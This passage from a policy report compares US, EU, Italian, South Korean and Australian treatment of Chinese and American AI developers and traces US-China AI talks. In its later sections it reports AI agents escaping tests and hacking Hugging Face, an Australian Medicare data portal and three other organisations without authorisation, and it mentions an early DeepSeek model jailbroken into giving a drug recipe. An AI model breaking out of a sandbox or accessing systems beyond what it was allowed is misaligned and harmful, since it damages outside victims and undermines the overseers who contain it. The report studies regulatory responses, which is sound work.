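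Counting published reports understates how much outsiders know about open Chinese models, because outsiders can test these models themselves. Singer mentions that an early DeepSeek model was easy to trick into ignoring its safeguards and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. But because Zhipu and DeepSeek can't recall their weights, testing before release matters more for them than for a company that can switch its model off.

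Apart from any resentment it caused, the listing may have reduced testing by limiting developers' computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) relays a claim that American limits on computing power leave Chinese developers with less of it for safety tests. A developer that is short of chips might well use what it has for training. But chip controls apply to the whole country, so this would have affected DeepSeek and MiniMax as well as Zhipu.

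The unlisted companies are a poor control group because the listing may have affected them too. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) treats seven Chinese developers as security threats, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Managers at DeepSeek and MiniMax have had good reason since January 2025 to think their companies could be listed next. If fear of being listed made these companies more careful or more secretive, it would have narrowed the gap between them and Zhipu, and a comparison of listed with unlisted developers would miss the effect.

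## Do blacklists stop governments from talking about AI?

Chinese developers can share test results with foreigners only as long as Beijing allows it, so talks between Beijing and Washington may matter more than anything an American agency tells a company. Critics of blacklists fear that each new listing makes those talks less likely. If they are right, contact should shrink or stop after Washington lists Chinese companies. A related claim is that Washington can secure talks by holding off on new listings, in which case contact should grow when the listings stop. The two governments may instead meet mainly for other reasons, such as trade or a frightening accident.

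The table gives the main American measures since 2022 and the main contacts on AI, along with a few related events.

| Date | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Restriction | BIS limits exports to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making them |
| 17 October 2023 | Restriction | BIS tightens those controls |
| 15 November 2023 | Contact | Presidents Biden and Xi agree in California to hold government talks on AI |
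| 9 May 2024 | Restriction | BIS lists 37 Chinese organisations, many of them in quantum technology |
| 14 May 2024 | Contact | The two governments hold their first talks on AI, in Geneva |
| 17 July 2024 | Suspension | China suspends arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan |
| 16 November 2024 | Contact | Biden and Xi agree in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
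| 2 December 2024 | Restriction | BIS lists 140 companies, mostly Chinese, connected with chipmaking |
| January and March 2025 | Restriction | BIS lists Zhipu, then the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| October 2025 | Restraint | BIS makes its last additions to the Entity List for 13 months; Trump and Xi agree a trade truce |
| May 2026 | Contact | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Beijing but sign nothing on it |
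| June 2026 | Restriction | The Pentagon accuses Alibaba and Baidu of supporting China's military |
| September 2026 | Contact | The governments hold an AI dialogue and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| 20 October 2026 | Restriction | The Department of Homeland Security bans DeepSeek from federal civilian systems |
| 16 November 2026 | Restriction | BIS limits remote access to advanced AI chips |
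| 19 November 2026 | Contact | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 23 November 2026 | Restriction | BIS lists the data-centre operator Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary |

### Talks under Biden

The chip controls of October 2022 affected Chinese AI more than any single listing could, but they did not prevent talks. Biden and Xi agreed to the talks four weeks after BIS tightened the controls. The Geneva meeting took place five days after BIS listed 37 Chinese organisations, and on the same day Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips.

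The Geneva talks achieved little. The American delegation complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was president. Restrictions may therefore make talks less productive without stopping them. But the two sides had sent different kinds of officials with different aims, and an American election was six months away, so the talks might have stalled even without the restrictions.

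Beijing does sometimes stop security talks over an unrelated grievance. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks, which had resumed only the previous November, because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. It had also suspended climate talks and cancelled several military ones in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

Both suspensions were about Taiwan. When Washington restricted Chinese technology, Beijing more often replied with trade restrictions of its own. The day after BIS listed 140 companies in December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and weapons. There are too few cases to establish a rule, and Beijing might treat the listing of a celebrated company such as DeepSeek as a matter of national pride. But these cases suggest that American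 officials planning a listing should worry about mineral supplies at least as much as about cancelled meetings.

The suspension of arms-control talks also didn't stop Xi from agreeing to the statement on nuclear weapons in Lima four months later. Leaders can evidently agree on a sentence while their officials aren't meeting, but they would need those officials to negotiate anything more detailed.

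### The listings that Washington held back

By late 2025 the Entity List had become part of the trade negotiations. On 29 September BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, Beijing announced broad new controls on rare earths, metals needed to make cars, chips and weapons, whose supply China dominates. Trump and Xi agreed a truce on 30 October, and each government suspended its new measure for a year.

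BIS then stopped adding companies to the list. Reuters reported in June 2026 (via The Straits Times) that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the entries. At least 75 of the companies were Chinese and worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

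Anonymous sources told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay. But the list had visibly stopped growing, and Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said the gap was already the longest in more than a decade.

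The Pentagon's accusation against Alibaba came the same month, and China's commerce ministry threatened to respond, according to Vedomosti's *Минторг Китая выразил недовольство включением Alibaba в черный список США* (2026). A Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would have seen one department holding back while another accused some of China's largest companies.

Beijing may not have known which companies Kessler had spared until Reuters reported it. If so, it had little reason to be grateful that DeepSeek in particular had been spared. After the report, the approved listing could also work as a threat, because the Commerce Department could publish it at any time.

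### A dialogue inside the trade talks

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, BIS had gone about seven months without a new listing. They discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). But they agreed to create a Board of Trade, a standing body for trade disputes.

The AI dialogue began in September as part of the regular trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Both men also lead their countries' trade talks. Diplomats had led the Chinese side in Geneva, so the governments had not simply resumed the earlier process.

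Trump and Xi met at the White House a few days later. Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). They still agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for their governments to tell each other about AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which match closely on both points. The main difference is that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government used "AI". The fact that both governments published nearly the same commitment is good evidence that they made it.

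However, the commitment left unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). If an American developer's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could decide that nobody had been hurt and stay silent without clearly breaking the agreement.

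Bessent described a more ambitious agenda on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would bring the talks close to the main norm at issue for developers, but officials could compare testing methods without requiring any company to use them.

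### Eight days in November

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, BIS released its rule on remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department had therefore helped write a major restriction on Chinese AI while he was preparing the next AI dialogue.

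China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" the next day (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). It also threatened countermeasures if the governments could not resolve the dispute. Then, on 18 November, Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport, the first time he had met a foreign leader at the airport since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They talked for an hour the following day.

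The new rule may even have made Beijing more eager to talk. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued that China needed to stop export controls from escalating and saw Trump as its best hope of doing so (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). This is one outsider's reading of Beijing's motives, but it fits the sequence of events better than the idea that restrictions make talks impossible.

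What the leaders agreed about AI is less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but accounts of China's official summary mention only a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the Chinese summary left out AI chips and that the White House had published no summary of its own by 20 November.

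Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, but that falls short of agreeing on guardrails. No official text is known to contain the reported phrase, and official sources support at most a promise to cooperate more.

Four days after the meeting, BIS ended its 13-month pause by listing Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips. According to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*, this may have been the first time BIS listed any part of Alibaba, and the administration had earlier dropped proposed restrictions on Alibaba's cloud business.

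Events in Washington explain the timing better than anything Alibaba did that week. About two weeks earlier, news broke that Nvidia's chief executive had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspected of spying for China. Beijing called the accusation groundless. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that members of Congress then asked why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and that Bessent publicly complained about its absence on 13 November.

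BIS did not detail any violation by Apex. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue all legal avenues. It had already sued over its place on the 1260H list. An industry analyst interviewed for Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* complained that Washington was acting on presumed risks instead of proven violations. The complaint fairly describes the reason BIS gave, though it is predictable in a newspaper owned by the Chinese state.

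The listings did not interrupt trade talks. American and Chinese officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the day of the listings and the day after, for their first farm trade talks under the Board of Trade. China's commerce ministry called the exchanges "candid, in-depth, and constructive", according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

The governments had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Abiri still gave November as the month of the meeting in a commentary that the Chinese news outlet Caixin published on 24 November. There is no public confirmation yet that the meeting took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

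China can respond without cancelling talks. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until late November, and the wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If China let the ban return while its officials kept discussing AI, the listings would have done harm that would not show up in a count of meetings.

### Did restrictions end the talks?

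Restrictions do not necessarily end talks. Governments arranged or held AI talks within weeks of new restrictions in 2023, in May 2024 and in November 2026. A dialogue took place three months after the June accusation against Alibaba and Baidu, and the leaders still met in November after the federal ban on DeepSeek in October.

But Washington has not yet taken the steps most likely to disrupt talks. It has never put DeepSeek on the Entity List or published the whole batch of more than 100 companies, and it released the November listings after the summit instead of before. Officials who feared a breakdown may have avoided the listings that would have caused one. The sanctions research has a similar selection effect, but here the missing cases would be the most provocative listings.

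Counting meetings could also miss a decline in what officials are willing to discuss. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation spent part of a rare meeting protesting about American restrictions. Time spent on protests can't be used to compare testing methods, though Chinese officials may have to protest before they can discuss anything else.

### Did restraint buy them?

Restraint in listings was clearly not necessary for talks, and it was not enough on its own. The Biden administration got both the Geneva talks and the Lima statement in a year of frequent listings, while seven months of restraint led to nothing signed on AI in May. The pause in listings did come before the September dialogue, as one would expect if restraint encourages talks.

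Washington had also eased one of its chip controls by licensing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced AI chip. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to develop their own. The concession is therefore unlikely to gain Washington much in return.

The pause could still have helped indirectly. Kessler reportedly wanted to avoid escalating tensions, and the AI dialogue took place inside the trade negotiations. If publishing 100 listings had ended the trade truce, it would probably have ended the AI dialogue too. On this interpretation, Washington held back the listings to protect its supply of rare earths, and the AI talks benefited because Bessent and He Lifeng were already meeting.

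Trade officials meet regularly and have authority, but placing AI talks inside trade talks means that a dispute over soybeans or tariffs could now interrupt a discussion of dangerous models. In 2024 Beijing suspended the arms-control talks because of a dispute over Taiwan, while other contacts continued. With a single negotiating channel, suspending talks on one subject would be more likely to stop talks on the others.

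### Trade, minerals and runaway agents

The trade truce explains the timing and setting of the September dialogue better than the listings do. Both governments had recently shown that they could hurt each other. Ganglani reports that China's rare-earth licensing in 2025 disrupted supplies and threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. American chip controls limited China's AI industry. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and each summit gave officials a deadline to have something to announce.

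Trade explains less about why they chose an incident channel. By then, accidents involving AI had become harder to ignore. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack. An incident channel would give them a way to do so.

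This suggests that trade brought the officials together and the accidents helped determine what they discussed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead also made him freer to approve talks. If so, a Chinese breakthrough could threaten the dialogue even if BIS blacklisted nobody.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and in 2026 they overlap too much to separate cleanly. The clearest test would be a large batch of listings while the truce, the summit calendar and public concern about accidents stayed the same. The listings of 23 November came close to those conditions, but they named seven companies tied to one smuggling investigation, and China could reasonably treat them as less serious than an attack on its leading developers.

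### From a meeting to a norm

None of these contacts is evidence that the governments will restrain their developers. To use the same terms as for developers, both governments have participated in talks and committed to a dialogue and a channel. They can show that they are keeping the commitment to a channel only when an incident happens and one of them reports it. That report would also count as disclosure, and it would be much more valuable than another summit statement.

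Bessent's account of Shenzhen shows how far an understanding between leaders can be from a usable norm. In the same interview, he said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first rule would seem to forbid an automatic gun on a warship from shooting down an incoming drone before any sailor can react, while the second might allow it because shooting down one drone is not a major operation.

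No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If one government later accused the other of breaking it, the two would first have to settle what they had agreed to. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

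The Lima statement of 2024 was narrower, because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and firmer, because both governments put it in writing. But it had no means of verification, and it probably committed each side to little that it was not already doing. Downs and colleagues would call it shallow. Chayes and Chayes might answer that the ozone agreements also began with modest promises. For that comparison to hold, the governments would have to follow Lima and Shenzhen with more demanding written rules, and they have not yet done so.

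### What the pause may have cost

Even if the pause in listings protected the talks, it may have let controlled technology reach companies that American officials considered dangerous. Luck compared the Entity List to a game of whack-a-mole, in which officials have to keep hitting new targets. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said the pause showed that trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool.

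Reuters' sources said that the listings awaiting publication included several Chinese companies targeted for supplying parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. Officials had also identified dozens of companies for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. One source said that listing obscure companies mattered most, because an American supplier may have no idea what they do. Suppliers are more likely to know of a prominent AI developer such as DeepSeek.

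Megaspeed is the best-documented example of delay. American authorities had been investigating it since 2024. Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to US authorities cited in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. BIS did not list it until 17 months later. An anonymous source told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power, so the business at stake was large.

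It is still unclear how much harm the delay did. Megaspeed says it obeys American export law, and a listing does not prove that a company committed a crime. Washington had also for years allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so some of the computing power Alibaba obtained this way may have been lawful. Diplomacy may not fully explain the delay. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

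The pause was also unusually blunt. To avoid offending Beijing, the department held back listings of drone suppliers and chip smugglers as well as DeepSeek. It could have listed the companies for which it had evidence of specific violations and postponed the listings most likely to upset the talks. Beijing might still have objected, but the talks had continued despite other restrictions, and the department would have warned American suppliers about the companies they were least likely to recognise.

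## How do regulators treat foreign AI developers under ordinary law?

While the United States and China negotiated, regulators elsewhere applied their own laws to developers from both countries. In a few places, the same authority dealt with an American developer and a Chinese one within a couple of years, allowing a more direct comparison than the American lists do. The European Union has gone furthest in writing rules that depend on a model's power rather than its developer's nationality.

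### The EU's capability test

The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These risks include biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The developers have to test their most advanced models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

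The Act calls this kind of danger "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> individual calculations, such as additions and multiplications. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, but may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a smaller model if its abilities or number of users justify them.

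Counting operations is only a rough way to measure capability. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a short piece of text) times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about a third of the EU's threshold. V3 was the basis for R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, so the company could worry US policymakers without triggering the EU's presumption. Chip controls also push Chinese developers to train efficiently, which makes a threshold based on computing power more likely to miss them.

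California and New York set the threshold ten times higher than the EU does, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and also consider company size. California's frontier law has applied since January 2026 and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier law. The revenue test exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties, but a young developer could train a very capable model before it earned that much. Like the EU's threshold, the Californian and New York tests apply regardless of a developer's home country.

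### Who signed the code of practice?

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 organisations have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are not on the list, although Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments.

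A company that doesn't sign the code of practice still has to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must show by other means that it complies. It also loses the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A developer of any nationality can get these advantages by signing, an option the American lists do not offer.

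The absence of Chinese developers from the code's signatories is weak evidence about their safety. A developer might comply without signing, as Meta says it can, or might prefer not to make promises to a foreign government. The public also learns less from a signature than it might expect. Mistral signed the code but had published no safety framework by June 2026. Under the code, signatories give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, so Mistral may have written one that outsiders can't read.

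### The Commission's first requests

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

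The AI Office began with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright. Mondaq puts the copyright group at more than thirty companies, which it says had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

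The AI Office therefore chose one group of companies to question based on their capabilities and the other based on their conduct. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies questioned included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She also said that the Commission had sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model. Nobody has published the Chinese companies' replies, so it is not yet clear whether they cooperated as fully as the American ones.

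OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced further questions. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

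Their answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. So far, the Commission has officially only asked questions.

The Commission has not ruled out the heavier penalties. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Asking questions first, then evaluating, and only then imposing penalties closely follows the idea of responsive regulation.

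It is less certain that the Act covers these incidents. The Act largely exempts research and testing that developers do before putting a model on the market, and the agents were being tested when they escaped. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts disagree about this. If the exemption applies, a rule meant for the most powerful models would not cover some of them before release, when their developers know least about them.

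Developers have disclosed information to a regulator in response to the requests, but there is no public evidence yet that the requests changed how anyone tests a model. The disclosure also relies on trust. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

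Rules that apply equally to every developer can also look discriminatory from abroad. Most of the developers above the threshold are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Chinese government makes much the same complaint about American chip rules. The EU has a better answer than the US does, because it questioned Chinese companies too and would apply the same duties to a European developer that crossed the threshold. The US government may not accept that answer, and a formal investigation of two leading American developers would test whether it does.

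### Italy's two orders

Privacy law has a longer record. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if they have no office there. Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, used it against OpenAI in 2023 and against DeepSeek in 2025.

| | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| First step | On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | On 28 January 2025 the Garante sent questions and allowed 20 days for answers |
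| Demands | A clear privacy notice, a legal basis for training, ways to object and correct errors, and age checks | Details of which data DeepSeek collected, where it got them, its legal basis, and whether it stored them in China |
| Reply | Blocked Italian users, then negotiated and made changes | Said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it |
| Outcome | ChatGPT returned on 28 April 2023; the Garante imposed a €15 million fine in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed | On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data |

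Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, let the American company OpenAI restore its service, while the Chinese company DeepSeek stayed blocked. Yet the Garante had treated DeepSeek more gently at the start, asking questions before giving an order. The cases diverged when the companies replied. OpenAI accepted the Garante's authority and disputed the details, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, which made corrections hard to negotiate.

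Within a month, OpenAI gave users a form to keep their conversations out of training and asked Italians to confirm their age. The Garante had made these specific demands with a deadline, and anyone could check them by opening the website. The later fine was partly for conduct that was harder to see, including training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failing to notify the Garante of a data breach in March 2023.

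DeepSeek withdrew from Italy in January. Its app had disappeared from Italian app stores before the order, and the company had no local office for the Garante to inspect and no obvious assets from which to collect a fine. The order also could not affect Italians who ran DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own computers, though those copies would not send their data to China.

A second Italian case suggests that the refusal was not permanent. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. DeepSeek offered to improve the warnings, and the authority made the commitments binding and closed the case around the end of the year. By then the company had been given months to hire lawyers and get used to foreign regulators. Adding a warning also costs far less than changing where a company keeps its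 data.

The AI Act tries to deal with developers that have no presence in the EU by requiring foreign companies to appoint a representative there. But it exempts open-source models that do not pose systemic risk, so the developers of some popular Chinese models may still have no representative in the EU.

### South Korea lets DeepSeek return

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, got much more cooperation from DeepSeek. That same week, on 31 January 2025, it asked the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February, and four days later it admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and offered to cooperate.

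DeepSeek then suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea from 15 February, on the regulator's advice. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The suspension gave both sides time to look at the details.

In April the regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without asking users or telling them in its privacy policy. DeepSeek had also sent the text that users typed to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said that it used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the app's interface, and that it had stopped sending users' text on 10 April. The regulator recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred text destroyed and ensure that its other overseas transfers had a legal basis. DeepSeek published a revised privacy policy, and South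 Koreans could download the app again from 28 April.

This is the clearest case of a Chinese developer changing its conduct under ordinary law. The regulator named the faults, DeepSeek corrected several of them, and the suspension ended after about ten weeks. Unlike Zhipu when BIS listed it, DeepSeek knew what it had to do to return to the market.

South Korea succeeded where the Garante had not, possibly because DeepSeek had two more weeks to prepare and the Korean suspension was milder. DeepSeek may also have valued South Korean customers more than Italian ones. The Garante's order may have helped too, by showing DeepSeek what would happen if it told another regulator that the law did not apply.

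The corrections concerned privacy, so they do not show that DeepSeek would let foreigners test a model for dangerous abilities, or delay a release if the tests went badly. The Chinese government has less reason to object to a better privacy notice than to foreign inspection of a leading model.

South Korea, too, combined ordinary and exceptional treatment. Several ministries blocked DeepSeek from their own computers in February 2025, while the privacy regulator was negotiating with the company. DeepSeek still cooperated with the regulator, which suggests that a narrow security ban need not prevent a regulator from getting results on other matters.

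The regulator had also penalised OpenAI, fining it 3.6 million won (less than $3,000) in 2023 for failing to report a data leak within 24 hours. The leak affected 687 South Koreans. The fine supports a claim of equal treatment, but it was far too small to deter a large developer from reporting late. Three years later, OpenAI's slowness to report an incident caused much more trouble in Australia.

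### Australia's ban and OpenAI's intrusion

On 4 February 2025 Australia ordered federal government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. The order cited the amount of data DeepSeek collected and the risk that a foreign government could demand that data in ways that conflicted with Australian law. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the approach did not depend on any particular country. The government gave DeepSeek no list of changes that would end the ban. Private citizens and businesses could still use the chatbot.

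Sixteen months later, on 19 June 2026 Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health agency. It retrieved public and non-public data from the portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

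OpenAI had documented the intrusion internally by 12 August but told nobody in the Australian government until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took almost 36 hours to notice the message, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI caused the longest delay, but the government's delay shows that a duty to report incidents also requires an office responsible for reading the reports.

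Existing law did little to speed this up. No Australian law clearly required an AI developer to report such an intrusion, and foreign rules would not necessarily have filled the gap. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a theft of health statistics probably would not count. Under the EU's code, signatories report serious cyberattacks involving their models within five days, but to the AI Office in Brussels, which has no duty to warn the Australian government.

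The government responded with a task force, a review and public criticism. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had waited to understand the facts, and had learned that it was better to report even partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

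In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. It will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from causing harm. The recommendation on reporting, however, asks the government only to "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

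None of this is likely to lead to a penalty for OpenAI over the June intrusion. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

OpenAI says its conduct has changed. It has promised to notify victims immediately, monitor training more closely and review its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By the October hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Australian pressure can explain only part of this disclosure, because OpenAI had begun looking through its records after the Hugging Face attack, which was already public.

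### Can Australia justify the difference?

Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices without any public finding that the company had hacked an Australian system. When an OpenAI agent hacked one, OpenAI was given a hearing. The comparison is awkward for a government that says its approach does not depend on a developer's country, though the two cases differ in real ways.

The measures address different dangers. The DeepSeek ban was meant to stop officials from typing sensitive information into a chatbot whose owner might have to hand it over. The Medicare agent attacked from outside, so removing ChatGPT from every government laptop would not have stopped it. A duty to report and an independent check of the model are better responses to an escaped agent, whoever built it.

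Ownership matters for the first danger. Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a company in Hangzhou has little chance of refusing. American authorities can also compel companies to hand over data, but the companies can challenge many such orders in court. A government can reasonably trust an ally with information it would not give to a rival, and Australia and the United States are close intelligence partners with an agreement on access to electronic data for criminal investigations. According to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, Australia's cybersecurity agency reports that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea have recently targeted Australia or its allies.

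Alliance ties are a weaker reason for going easy on a late report. A vulnerability in a government server stays open just as long when a friendly developer delays reporting it as when a hostile one does. Australia also wants American AI companies to invest there, and its security agencies have argued that letting those companies train models locally would give the government "access and influence". These interests may be sensible, but a Chinese developer could not offer the same things even if it tested and reported more carefully than OpenAI.

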